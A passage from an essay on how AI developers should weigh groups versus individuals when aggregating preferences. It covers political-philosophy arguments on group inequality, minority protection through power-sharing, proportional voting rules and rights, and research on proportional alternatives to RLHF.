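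But ruling out chance doesn't prove injustice. Eyal (2018), in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, accepts that group comparisons are useful but denies that gaps between groups are unfair in themselves. Japanese-American women live longer than European-American women, but surely not by oppressing them. Hay fever may be more common in rich, leafy neighbourhoods, but nobody would call that an injustice to the rich. Even an unjust cause doesn't always change what people are owed. A doctor with two equally wounded patients shouldn't treat one first because he was stabbed and the other was hit by a falling icicle.

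Some people reply that a gap between groups is unfair because it gives members of the worse-off group worse chances. Black children in the United States, for example, are more likely than white children to die within the next year. Eyal answers that not every black child has worse chances, since the children of black millionaires are safer than the average white child. A person also belongs to many groups with different averages. An educated Estonian man's life expectancy looks poor if we class him only as an Estonian man and much better if we also consider his education, and it would be odd to say that he has both good and bad chances.

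Eyal's answer seems hasty if a black child of average income still faces dangers because of race, such as worse treatment in hospital. But in that case the individual child has the complaint, and it is about the treatment. Eyal and Young agree that groups matter morally only through their effects on individuals.

Eyal's most useful point is that inequality between groups tends to increase inequality between persons, because it gives the same people several disadvantages. Take four goods: a decent income, healthy lungs, effective pain treatment and good housing. Suppose that half the population has each of them. If having one doesn't affect the chance of having another, only one person in 16 lacks all four. If one group has all four and the other has none, that rises to one in two. Inequality in each good is the same in both cases, but inequality in the number of goods people have, measured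 by its variance, is four times as high in the second.

A person-level measure detects disadvantage that builds up across goods if it adds up everything that happens to each person, but not if it covers one good at a time. AI developers often measure one good at a time. They may ask some people about medical answers, others about legal answers and others about religious ones. Nobody has rated all three, so the developer has no personal totals to compare. The developer can still check whether the same groups come last on every topic, so group averages are useful even to someone who cares only about individuals.

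Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, defends a larger role for groups. He accepts normative individualism, the view that only individual persons matter morally in the end, and adds that they all matter equally. But he includes people who aren't born yet. Nobody can list them or ask what they want, but we can assess the position of the groups they will be born into. When women in some countries changed what society expected of them at home and at work in the 20th century, they changed the options of millions of women and men who came later. Measuring only the effects on people alive at the time would have missed most of this. Lyon concludes that we can assess groups for the sake of individuals.

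Lyon's argument is persuasive about long-lasting effects. If a chatbot steered girls away from engineering, the harm might fall mainly on women who have never used it, and no user's reward score would include it. To see the harm, a developer would have to look at how the system affects the position of women as a group. But if every future person matters equally, a change in the position of a group with many future members matters more than the same change for a group with few. The argument therefore supports assessing effects on groups, with weights that reflect the groups' size.

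### From group gaps to group votes

Anyone who measures inequality among several groups of different sizes has to decide how much each group counts. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, give the case for weighting groups equally and the case for weighting them by population. If we have decided that equality between races is a priority, it seems wrong to care less about a gap because the race it affects is small. But a county or a race matters because of the people in it. If all US counties count equally, each of the 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as each of the 10 million residents of Los Angeles County.

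Weighting groups equally rather than by population can reverse the measured trend in inequality between them. Harper and colleagues found that inequality in life expectancy among US counties rose by 21.2% between about 1970 and about 2000 on a measure that weights counties equally, but fell by 10.4% on one that weights them by population.

Weighting is only part of the reason. The equal-weight measure also compares every county with the one that has the highest life expectancy, while the other measure compares counties with the national average. By the equal-weight measure's formula, life expectancy in the average county rose by about 6 years, from 70.7 to 76.5, but the highest county figure rose by 11, from 85.0 to 96.1. A life expectancy of 96 probably reflects a handful of deaths in a very small county. Harper and colleagues had already excluded two counties with estimates of 4 and 102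 years. Measures that give tiny units full weight are especially prone to this kind of error.

South Africa offers a cleaner comparison, because Stewart and colleagues calculated the same index, the coefficient of variation, with and without population weights. It measures how far the groups' average incomes lie from the national average. From 1975 to 2000, the unweighted index for the country's four racial groups rose while the weighted index fell. Black South Africans were the poorest group and a growing share of the population, which held down the national average, so the averages of richer groups moved further above it. Yet black incomes had risen considerably relative to white incomes. Stewart and colleagues recommend population weights because a change in the position of a large group affects more people. Larger reviews of health data also often use population-weighted measures. *Inequality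 in Utilization of Maternal Healthcare Services in Low‑ and Middle‑Income Countries* describes several that cover all subgroups and account for their sizes.

A developer can build the same kind of measure into the objective for an AI system. Let m(a) be the average score of option a over all persons and m_g(a) its average in group g. Then

spread(a) = √( Σ_g (n_g/N) × (m_g(a) − m(a))² )

is the size-weighted gap between groups, and the developer can choose the option with the highest value of

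m(a) − λ × spread(a)

where λ says how much the gap matters. In the running example, option A's average is 0.157 higher than B's, but its spread is 0.127, compared with only 0.010 for B. A wins if λ is below about 1.3, and B wins if it is higher. So a developer who cares enough about group gaps can reach the same choice as one group one vote, with weights that follow population throughout.

A small group can still noticeably affect a measure that weights groups by size. The group of 10 is 1% of the population, but it accounts for 19% of the sum under the square root for option A, because its average is so far from everyone else's. But in a country of millions, a group of 10 would hardly affect the total. When the concern is one particular group, Stewart and colleagues recommend comparing its average with the overall average. Under option A, the group of 10 has about a quarter of the average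 score, and that ratio would be just as alarming in a much larger country.

Adopting this objective means giving up anonymity, because moving from the separated society to the mixed one would reduce the spread even though people have only swapped scores. Someone who accepts anonymity could still treat gaps between groups as a warning sign that the scores leave something out. Neither position requires giving groups equal weight.

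Giving each group an equal vote can also favour a small group that is already privileged, as white South Africans were. In 1996, black people were 77% of the country's population and white people 10.9%. With one vote for each of the four racial groups, a white person would have had seven times the weight of a black person.

Stewart's concern about political exclusion supports giving every group some share of power, but her measure of fairness is proportional. Stewart and colleagues divide a group's share of political posts by its share of the population, so 1 means fair representation. If each South African group had held a quarter of the posts, the result would have been 0.32 for black people and 2.3 for white people. They warn that a minority can have a fair share of posts by this measure and still lose whenever the majority decides.

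## Do minorities need group votes to be protected?

Suppose 30 out of 100 voters always vote the same way. To win, they need 21 of the other 70. If the 70 usually disagree among themselves, the 30 will often win and may decide the result. If the 70 vote as a bloc against them, the 30 lose every time, even though everyone has one equal vote. Political theorists call a group that keeps losing this way a persistent minority.

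Group votes are one way to protect minorities. Other ways keep one person one vote but let minorities win some of the decisions, or exclude some decisions from the vote.

### When majority rule stops being fair

Lani Guinier, a law professor who had worked on voting cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, found a persistent minority in Phillips County, Arkansas, in the 1980s. As she recounts in her 1994 talk *The Tyranny of the Majority*, black people made up 53% of the county's population but only 44% of its electorate, and nearly everyone voted along racial lines. A black candidate could come first when several white candidates split the white vote. But winning required a majority, so the top two candidates met in a run-off two weeks later, and white voters united behind the white candidate. No black candidate had won a county-wide election that century.

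In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier explains why people normally accept majority rule. Members of today's majority may be in the minority tomorrow, so they have a reason to treat the losers as they would want to be treated, but members of a permanent majority don't have that reason.

Guinier's alternative came from her four-year-old son. A children's magazine showed six children choosing a game, with four voting for tag and two for hide-and-seek. Her son said they would play both, starting with tag. If a 30% minority took turns with the majority like this, it would get its way on about 30% of issues.

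For elections, Guinier proposed cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give them all to one candidate. With five seats, a group with more than a sixth of the voters can guarantee itself one seat, and a group with more than a third can guarantee itself two. Black voters in Phillips County could therefore have secured two of the five seats. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* points out that none of this conflicts with one person one vote. Every voter has the same five votes, and the rule doesn't mention race.

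Minority legislators can still be outvoted, so Guinier also suggested giving them a veto on issues critical to the minority. The legal scholar Richard Briffault, in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* (1995), accepts that a permanent majority can be unfair but doubts that legislators could take turns. The minority's victories would have to be proportional to its numbers in both count and importance, and Briffault expects either deadlock or close supervision by outsiders. This objection is weaker for an AI system that makes thousands of similar decisions, because a developer can count how often each side gets its way.

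### Averaging gives a minority less than its share

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging preferences gives a 30% minority less than 30% of the influence. They examined a method that other researchers had proposed in 2018 for self-driving cars. It used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose who should die in an unavoidable crash. The method describes each outcome by a list of features, x, and each person by a list of weights, θ, for how much each feature matters to them. A person's score for an outcome is θ · x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The car scores outcomes with the average of everyone's weights.

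Feffer and colleagues simplified the population to two groups whose members all agree with one another. If the minority's share is α, the car uses

θ_car = α × θ_minority + (1 − α) × θ_majority

Averaging people's scores for each outcome would give the same ranking, so this is the person-level mean in another form.

The angle between two people's lists of weights measures how much they disagree. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose weights are φ degrees apart disagree about φ/180 of all pairs of outcomes. If the car's weights are δ degrees from the majority's, the minority wins δ/φ of the disputes. The table applies this to a minority of 30%.

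| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two groups want exactly opposite things, the minority's weights cancel only part of the majority's, and the average still points in the majority's direction. One group one vote would give each group a weight of a half, so the minority would win half the disputes whenever the angle between the groups' values is below 180°, even if it contained only 1% of the people.

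These figures assume that people report their preferences honestly. If people can misreport them, the majority can always cancel out whatever the minority reports. For example, if a minority of 30% exaggerates as effectively as it can, the majority can report weights about 25° from its true ones, in the direction away from the minority, so that the average exactly matches the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins 100% of disputes in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are nearly opposed (more than about 155° apart, for a minority of 30%).

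Members of a group can do this without coordinating, but they need to know the sizes of the groups and where the average lies. Paid raters usually know neither, so the danger is probably greater in public consultations that show results as they come in.

Feffer and colleagues discuss random dictatorship, a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. But using a single draw to set a car's whole moral code would leave a great deal to chance. A new draw for each decision would let the minority decide about 30% of the time, though it would also make the car unpredictable.

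### Group votes and vetoes

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for dividing power among groups by design. In his model, which political scientists call consociationalism, all important groups sit in government, and they hold posts in proportion to their size. Each group runs its own affairs as far as possible and can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. His *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) recommends proportional elections and a constitution that requires groups or parties to share power in the cabinet.

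The argument for group votes is that, in a divided country, a group that expects to lose every election may see no reason to accept the results. Horowitz (1993), a political scientist, observed that people in such countries tend to confuse exclusion from the government with exclusion from the community.

Yet Horowitz is also a leading critic of Lijphart's remedy. Horowitz (2014) contrasts it with a centripetal approach, which keeps majority rule but designs elections so that moderate politicians gain by compromising on ethnic issues and forming majority coalitions across ethnic lines. Horowitz warns that strong guarantees such as minority vetoes can leave a government unable to act, and that this deadlock may be very hard to escape.

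Northern Ireland illustrates both sides. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, members of the Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or Other. Most business needs only a simple majority, but some decisions, including the budget, need cross-community support. A proposal can get this in two ways:

- Parallel consent: a majority of all members voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists.
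- Weighted majority: 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of unionists and at least 40% of nationalists.

Thirty members can also demand a cross-community vote on other matters by signing a petition of concern.

Voters in 2022 elected 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. Suppose all 90 vote on a budget, and every nationalist, every Other and 14 unionists support it. It gets 67 votes, or 74%, but fails because only 38% of unionists support it. If instead all the Others oppose the budget and everybody else supports it, it passes with 72 votes. So 23 unionists can block a measure that 18 Others can't, partly because there are fewer Others, but also because Others have no threshold of their own. Their votes count only towards the overall total, so they could block a measure by themselves only if they made up at least half of those voting.

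In November 2001, David Trimble narrowly failed to win the unionist majority he needed to become First Minister, although more than 70% of voting members supported him. A few days later, three Alliance Party members, who normally sat as Others, redesignated themselves as unionists, and Trimble won. They had to join a group they didn't identify with for their votes to count toward that majority. Bosnia's constitution goes further by reserving some offices for members of three named peoples.

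The veto has also protected positions that have little to do with being a minority community. In 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party, then the largest party, blocked the motion with a petition of concern. Gay people were also a minority, but the rules did not recognise them as one. Since 2022, a petition has needed support from members of at least two parties.

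Horowitz's worry about paralysis has also proved justified. Each side's leading party can bring down the government by leaving the joint leadership. Sinn Féin did this in 2017, and it took about three years to restore the government. The Democratic Unionists did it in 2022, and it took about two. Supporters of power-sharing can reply that the peace has largely held since 1998, and that this matters far more than efficient government.

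*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) argues that a group's veto should have to pass a test of public reason, which broadly means that the group must offer reasons that people outside it could accept. This would discourage frivolous vetoes. But somebody would have to judge the reasons, and if the majority appointed the judges, the veto would offer little protection.

An AI developer who gave vetoes to religions or nationalities would face the same difficulties without the same benefit, since chatbot users aren't deciding whether to live under a common government. And when a group blocked a rule, the developer would be left to decide the matter, as with Polis's near-veto.

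Some forms of power-sharing don't specify groups in advance. Juon (2020) distinguishes corporate power-sharing, which gives specific ethnic groups quotas and vetoes, from liberal power-sharing, which lets voters determine which groups matter. Computer scientists have developed the liberal approach furthest, with rules that protect any large enough set of people who agree.

### Proportional lists of opinions

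Suppose n people approve or reject a set of opinions and an organiser must choose k of the opinions to list in a report. The list satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same opinion, at least one of those people approves of something on the list. With 1,000 people and a list of ten, n/k is 100. If 300 people approve of the same opinion, at most 99 of them can be left with nothing they approve of, because 100 would violate the condition. The members of such a group need only share an opinion, whatever their religion or age. The condition guarantees the group some representation but doesn't let it keep other people's opinions off the list.

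Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared this approach with consensus-seeking methods on data from Remesh, a platform where Americans had discussed the right to protest. They focused on the two most divisive questions, which had 105 and 307 participants. For each method and list length, they counted the people who approved of nothing on the list.

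Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. The popular opinions tended to resemble one another, so they pleased the same people. Bridging here meant ranking opinions by their lowest approval rate in any of five political groups. It consistently did better than popularity but usually left more people unrepresented than the proportional methods did. The proportional methods' advantage was largest for lists of two or three opinions. On longer lists, a method that spread its choices across the range of opinion sometimes beat them.

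Hafid and colleagues also designed a method that assigns roughly equal numbers of people to each opinion and avoids near-duplicates. It usually gave the best representation on the shortest lists. Bridging aims to find a single opinion acceptable to every political group, and it remained the best way to do that. The results also held on data from a British citizens' assembly, which included no predicted votes.

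To compare political groups, the researchers used the share of unrepresented people in the median group. They chose the median so that one extreme group wouldn't dominate the comparison, but a method could therefore fail one group badly without its score getting worse. Including a view in a report also doesn't guarantee that it will influence a decision. If the list contains both "protesters must never block roads" and "blocking roads is a legitimate tactic", someone still has to decide what an AI system should tell a user.

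### Taking turns across many decisions

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) applies the idea to decisions themselves. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, a majority vote on each prompt rejects emojis every time, and the model learns never to use them. A proportional method would keep track of each rater across prompts and favour emojis on about 40% of them.

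Peters recommends a voting rule that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894. In one version, each decision creates a burden of 1, which the people who approve of it share. The rule picks the option that would leave its supporters with the smallest burden each. With 60 people against emojis and 40 in favour, the first decision goes against emojis, because 1/60 is less than 1/40. A second decision against emojis would raise the burden on each of the 60 to 2/60, which is more than 1/40, so the second decision goes in favour. After five decisions, three have gone against emojis and two in favour. In general, if 30% of voters agree on at least one option in every decision, they will approve of the result in at least 30% of decisions.

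Peters tested such rules with Nikhil Chandak and Shashwat Goel in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), using dilemmas from the Moral Machine on which people disagreed strongly. Five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than approval voting, and voters at the 25th percentile were more satisfied. The researchers also trained one model on everyone's combined answers, which is close to what ordinary RLHF does. This model made the same choice as approval voting in 84% of rounds, so pooling the data had much the same effect as letting the largest bloc win.

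A developer can't apply this to every rating. Peters notes that raters' choices mix judgments of quality with matters of taste. If 40% of raters believe a medical myth, a fair model shouldn't repeat it in 40% of its answers. Taking turns also makes little sense when one side's turn would seriously harm the other. For example, a rule that allowed a chatbot to insult a minority in up to 70% of conversations wouldn't give that minority the protection it wants.

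Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, return to the problem that Feffer and colleagues found and solve it without changing the rule from one decision to the next. They replace the ordinary average of people's weights with the angular mean, the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's weights. For a majority and a minority φ degrees apart, this means choosing δ, the angle from the majority, to minimise

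(1 − α) × δ² + α × (φ − δ)²

The solution is δ = α × φ, so the minority wins exactly a share α of the disputes. A 30% minority would win 30% of them in every row of the earlier table.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group with a share α of the population agrees with the resulting ranking on at least a share α of all pairs, averaged over many decisions. The proof assumes that the items to be ranked are spread evenly in all directions. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it also counts the pairs on which everybody agrees. A random ranking would agree with each person on half of all pairs on average, which is more than the theorem guarantees any minority. The theorem protects a group from a rule that nearly always opposes it, but doesn't ensure that the group does well.

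The researchers tested the rule on people's priorities for self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations. In the original data, people mostly agreed, and all the methods gave almost the same results. They then created harder versions by keeping only the two features that divided people most. The table shows their results, converted to the share of pairs on which the worst-served person agreed with the ranking.

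| Data (number of people) | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations (19) | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Self-driving cars (137) | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidney transplants (404) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 19% |

The angular mean always beat the ordinary average and met its guarantee in all three cases. But when each person is entitled to only 1/404 of the agreement, meeting the guarantee still leaves somebody who disagrees with more than 99% of the ranking. Proportional Sequential Borda did far better. It picks the item with the most Borda points, reduces the weight of the people who gave it those points, and repeats. It can respond to each new set of items, while the angular mean gives a developer one fixed list of weights that anybody can inspect.

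### Proportional answers without group labels

Phragmén's rule requires a record of which choices came from the same person, which many training datasets don't have. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate the groups from pooled comparisons alone. For each possible answer, they find the rival that does best against it and record the share of people who still prefer the answer. The people who rank an answer first prefer it to every rival, so their share can't be larger than this figure. The model then picks an answer at random, with each answer's probability proportional to its figure.

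Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 20% rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Ranked first by | Support against best rival | Probability (Kim and colleagues) | Probability (ordinary RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 37.5% | 0% |
| B | 35% | 55% | 45.8% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 16.7% | 0% |

Without its usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ordinary RLHF would always give B, which has the highest Borda score. The new method gets the proportions only roughly right, because who ranks which answer first can't be fully worked out from pairwise comparisons. But every answer gets at least about 83% of its fair share, which is that share divided by 1.2, the sum of the third column.

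Proportionality lowers average satisfaction. Kim and colleagues tested RLHF and the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred RLHF's recommendation to a randomly picked film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. The proportional method also reduced the gain from lying. In a version that slightly favoured popular films, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points under RLHF.

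The gains were less consistent when the researchers fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters. On questions of style, the worst-represented group's answers got 50% of their proportional share, up from 38% with DPO, and people liked the answers almost as much as DPO's. On questions about the level of expertise, the figure rose only from 13% to 14%.

A proportional mix of answers doesn't necessarily satisfy users. If 20% of people want answer C, every user gets it about a sixth of the time, whether or not they want it. This adds variety to film recommendations, but it means that a user who asks about abortion or euthanasia could get a different moral position each time.

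### Rights that no vote can override

Proportionality limits how often a minority loses. Rights limit what it can lose. A developer can build them into either voting rule by restricting the options before counting anything:

choose the option with the highest W(a), among options that violate nobody's rights

If option A in the running example required the system to reveal people's religion to their employers, it would be ruled out even though 900 of the 1,000 people preferred it. The group of 10 wouldn't need extra votes or recognition as a group, and a single person would have the same protection.

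Briffault describes this as the strategy of the US Bill of Rights, which bars legislators from infringing certain vital interests and leaves judges to enforce the limits. Some evidence suggests that it works better than dividing up power. *Safeguarding Democracy* compares types of power-sharing across countries and finds that only constraints on leaders, such as independent courts and constitutional rights, consistently help democracies survive, whether or not a country has had a recent civil war. Quotas and similar guarantees of inclusion don't consistently do so. Minorities are seldom safe without democracy, though the study looks at whether democracies survive, not at how well minorities fare in them.

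Guinier's work shows that rights of this kind don't secure the help a minority may need. As Briffault explains, traditional safeguards stop a majority from taking things away from a minority. Black voters in places like Phillips County wanted the government to act, for example by reducing poverty, and they couldn't get that by limiting what it did. Similarly, a right not to be insulted by a chatbot doesn't oblige anyone to make it work well in a minority language. A developer could add a right to a minimum quality of service, like the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, but this costs money and may lower quality for others.

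Somebody also has to write the list of rights. If the developer lets a majority vote decide what goes on it, a persistent minority can lose that vote too. If the developer writes it alone, minorities depend on the developer's judgment. The longer the list, the more often one person's rights will conflict with another's, and somebody must again decide whose view should prevail.

### Which minorities each remedy protects

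The remedies differ most in how they treat minorities that are very small and minorities that are scattered across the recognised groups.

| Remedy | 30%, with its own group | 30%, scattered | 1%, with its own group | 1%, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group votes or vetoes | Strong protection | Little or none | Strong protection | Little or none |
| Proportional rules | About 30% of decisions | About 30% of decisions | About 1% of decisions | About 1% of decisions |
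| Rights | Against listed harms | Against listed harms | Against listed harms | Against listed harms |

Whether group votes protect a minority depends on how the groups are defined. If a 30% minority makes up 30% of each of ten recognised groups, it can lose all ten group votes. The US Senate gives small states extra power. Briffault calculated from the 1990 census that 26 states with less than a fifth of the population could supply a majority of senators. But black Americans aren't a majority in any state, so equal votes for states don't give them control of any seats. Blind people are a minority in every country, so they would likewise gain little if an AI developer gave each country one vote.

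A proportional rule represents a scattered minority as well as a concentrated one, provided that its members vote alike. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier recommends cumulative voting because it helps Latino voters whose neighbourhoods are too far apart to form a majority in any one district. However, representation still depends heavily on a group's size. In the running example, justified representation guarantees the group of 90 a place once a list has 12 opinions, but guarantees the group of 10 a place only once the list has 100.

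Only rights or a group-level rule can do much to protect a group that small. Equal group votes would give it a third of the total weight on every question, even those where it has no special stake, and MaxMin-RLHF would give it all the weight whenever it was the worst off. Rights protect it on the questions where losing would be intolerable and leave the rest to a vote in which each person counts once.

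## Do groups have interests beyond those of their members?

Counting each person once would leave something out if groups had interests of their own. People who say that a language community has an interest in how an AI system works may mean that belonging to it changes what each member needs, that members can enjoy some goods only together, or that the community is itself an agent with its own interests. All three claims could be true, but only the third adds an entity for a developer to count besides the members.

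### A small language among 1,000 people

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 speak a small language. A developer could make its model work well in that language, but this would slightly slow the service for everyone else. Each speaker would gain 0.2 and each of the other 900 would lose 0.03.

The 100 speakers would gain an average of 0.2 each, or 20 in total, and the 900 others would lose an average of 0.03 each, or 27 in total. The total loss is larger than the total gain, so the developer doesn't support the language under the person-level rule. It does support the language under the group-level rule, because the average of 0.2 and −0.03 is 0.085, which is positive. This rule gives each speaker nine times as much weight as each of the others.

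If every person has equal weight, support wins only if each speaker gains more than 0.27, but if every group has equal weight, a gain above 0.03 is enough. At a gain of 0.04, support would therefore win under equal group weights even though the speakers would gain 4 in total and the others would lose 27.

The person-level sum is wrong if the developer's figure of 0.2 leaves out much of what speakers would gain, and a group vote may happen to correct it. If the figure is complete, the group vote counts the same gain nine times.

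### Belonging to a group changes what a person needs

Will Kymlicka made the best-known case for the importance of cultural membership in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) explains, Kymlicka values cultures for what they do for individuals. A free person needs options, and a culture provides a "context of choice" that supplies those options and makes them meaningful. Kymlicka also argues that people's self-respect depends partly on how others regard their culture, though Spinner-Halev notes in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights* that this argument is less prominent in the later book.

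If Kymlicka is right, a developer can easily underestimate what speakers would gain. A chatbot in the small language may be a convenience for a bilingual office worker, but somebody who reads no other language may need it to understand a prescription or help a child with homework. If the average gain were 0.3 instead of 0.2, supporting the language would win by 30 to 27 with everybody counted once.

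Kymlicka also argues that fairness requires the majority to share the burden of protecting minority cultures. Members of a minority can lose their culture because the majority outbids them for resources or outvotes them on policy, and nobody chooses the culture they are born into. Governments can't be neutral between cultures, since they have to run schools and offices in some language. AI developers can't be neutral either, because a model will work better in some languages than in others.

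This is a reason to support the language even if 0.2 is the right figure. The developer would only have to count each speaker's gain a little more than 1.35 times as heavily as the others' losses. But this extra weight would depend on how much the speakers had suffered from bad luck, whereas group votes set it by head count. With 10 speakers among 1,000 people, a group vote would count each speaker 99 times as much as anyone else. With 500 speakers, it would give them no extra weight, however badly the model served them. Speakers of smaller languages may well be worse served, but a developer can measure that directly.

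The political philosopher Brian Barry rejected Kymlicka's argument in 2001. Barry accepted that society owes special help to people with disabilities, because a disability limits what a person can do. But he thought culture and religion affect which opportunities people are willing to take, not which ones are open to them. He concluded that people should bear the burdens of their own beliefs and customs. One reply is that an opportunity isn't really open to someone if taking it would be an excessive burden.

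Barry's distinction separates two kinds of speakers. A bilingual speaker who prefers the small language already has the opportunity to use the chatbot, while someone who speaks only that language doesn't. Even a developer who agreed with Barry would have a reason to help the monolingual speaker, but a group vote gives both speakers the same extra weight.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has questioned cultural rights since *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He holds that only individuals have rights, including the right to form and leave associations, and that the state should treat cultural groups with indifference. On this view, a language community may build its own model, but nobody owes it special help. Indifference is easier to accept from one company among many than from a government, because a dissatisfied user can try another chatbot. But that option is of little use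 to speakers whose language is too small for any company to support.

In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, Kukathas (1997) also criticised how Kymlicka sorts groups. Kymlicka gives the strongest rights to national minorities that were absorbed by a larger state, such as indigenous peoples. Immigrants get weaker rights because they chose to move. But the children of migrants made no such choice, and many refugees had little choice. A developer who followed Kymlicka closely would have to know how a user's family came to live in the country.

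### Goods that people can only enjoy together

Everyone in a city shares its clean air, but each person would benefit from it just as much if nobody else did. In 1988 the legal philosopher Denise Réaume contrasted such goods with what she called participatory goods, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Friendship, team games and good parties are examples. A shared language is partly like this, since its last speaker has nobody to talk to in it.

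Réaume argued that only a group can have a right to a participatory good. She meant a right against outsiders, who must not interfere with the good and may have to help sustain it. She didn't think a language community could force reluctant people to speak its language.

Suppose in the example that a speaker would gain 0.05 from asking the new model private questions if no one else had access to it. If all 100 speakers have access, they can also use it to write to one another, subtitle local videos and prepare lessons, so each gains 0.2. A developer who asked people only about their private use would find a total gain of 5 and miss three quarters of the benefit. If the developer instead asked what each person would gain from everyone having access, the answers would add up to 20, which includes every speaker's benefit from the shared good.

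In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes two conceptions of group rights. On the corporate conception, a right belongs to the group as a single entity, much as an individual right belongs to a person. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and it rests on their own interests and moral standing. Members can hold a collective right even to a good they can enjoy only together, so the existence of such goods doesn't prove that the group has moral standing of its own.

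The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of collective rights. In Raz's account, people have a collective right to a public good when three conditions hold:

- Their interests justify placing a duty on somebody else.
- They have those interests as members of the group.
- No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

Jones illustrates this with a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's safety may not justify building a network of walkways, but the safety of all the pedestrians together may.

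In the language example, one speaker's gain of 0.2 is too small to justify a total loss of 27, but the combined gains of 136 speakers are enough. A collective right of this kind therefore depends on how many people are in the group. Jones thinks it would be implausible to ignore the size of a linguistic minority when deciding whether the public must pay to provide for its language, but one group one vote gives every group the same weight whatever its size.

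Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, defend the importance of what they call encompassing groups, such as nations and some religious groups, whose cultures shape their members' work, family life and leisure. People belong to these groups because of who they are, without having to achieve anything. If a group's culture decays, its members have fewer and less attractive options, and if outsiders ridicule it, their self-respect suffers.

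Margalit and Raz also say that a group's interests can't be reduced to those of its members. An American moon landing may serve the country's interest by raising the world's admiration for it, without making any American better off. But they think a group's interest matters morally only because of its value to individuals, so that, other things being equal, "numbers matter". They therefore reject the claim that a group's size makes no difference, which a defender of equal group votes needs.

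They don't endorse simple addition either. They reject the idea of officials trading one person's interests against another's to maximise overall satisfaction, and they expect many conflicts to have several reasonable solutions. A developer who shared their doubts might consider 20 against 27 too close to settle the matter, especially if the figures were rough estimates.

Réaume and others object to basing rights on totals, because enough tiny interests can then outweigh a serious one. In the example, 900 losses of 0.03 outweigh 100 gains of 0.2. Someone who compared people one at a time would find that each speaker has much more at stake than any non-speaker, and would support the language. This would still be a judgment about individuals, because it would be the same if the 100 people shared no language but all needed the same feature.

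### Counting the same gain twice

The table compares ways of counting gains and losses in the example. In the last row, each of the 900 others has a weight of 1 and each speaker has a weight of 9.

| What the developer counts | Speakers' gain | Others' loss | Support the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use only (0.05 per speaker) | 5 | 27 | No |
| Private and shared use (0.2 per speaker) | 20 | 27 | No |
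| Private and shared use, plus an overlooked benefit of 0.1 | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| The speakers' total counted once for them and again for their group | 40 | 27 | Yes |
| Both groups' totals counted twice | 40 | 54 | No |
| Equal group votes | 180 | 27 | Yes |

Going from 5 to 20 or from 20 to 30 corrects an omission, because each speaker gains more than the developer first thought. Going from 20 to 40 is double counting, because the language community's gain consists of its members' gains, which the developer has already counted. If the developer treats both groups alike and doubles the others' loss too, the original result returns.

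Somebody might reply that the speakers form a real community and the other 900 people don't. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes an organised body, such as a political party, from a collection of people, such as those waiting at a bus stop. The 900 others may have nothing in common except that they don't speak the language. But this is also a reason against a group vote, which gives "everybody else" a single vote as if they were a community.

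### Groups as agents

A benefit to a group would be something more than the benefits to its members if the group had interests separate from theirs. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as states, churches and companies, are agents in their own right because they can form beliefs and goals, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. A group's attitudes depend on those of its members but aren't simply their sum.

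Jones gives an example of how the interests of a group and a member can conflict. A football club that wants to win has an interest in dropping a weak player, even if the player badly wants to stay in the team.

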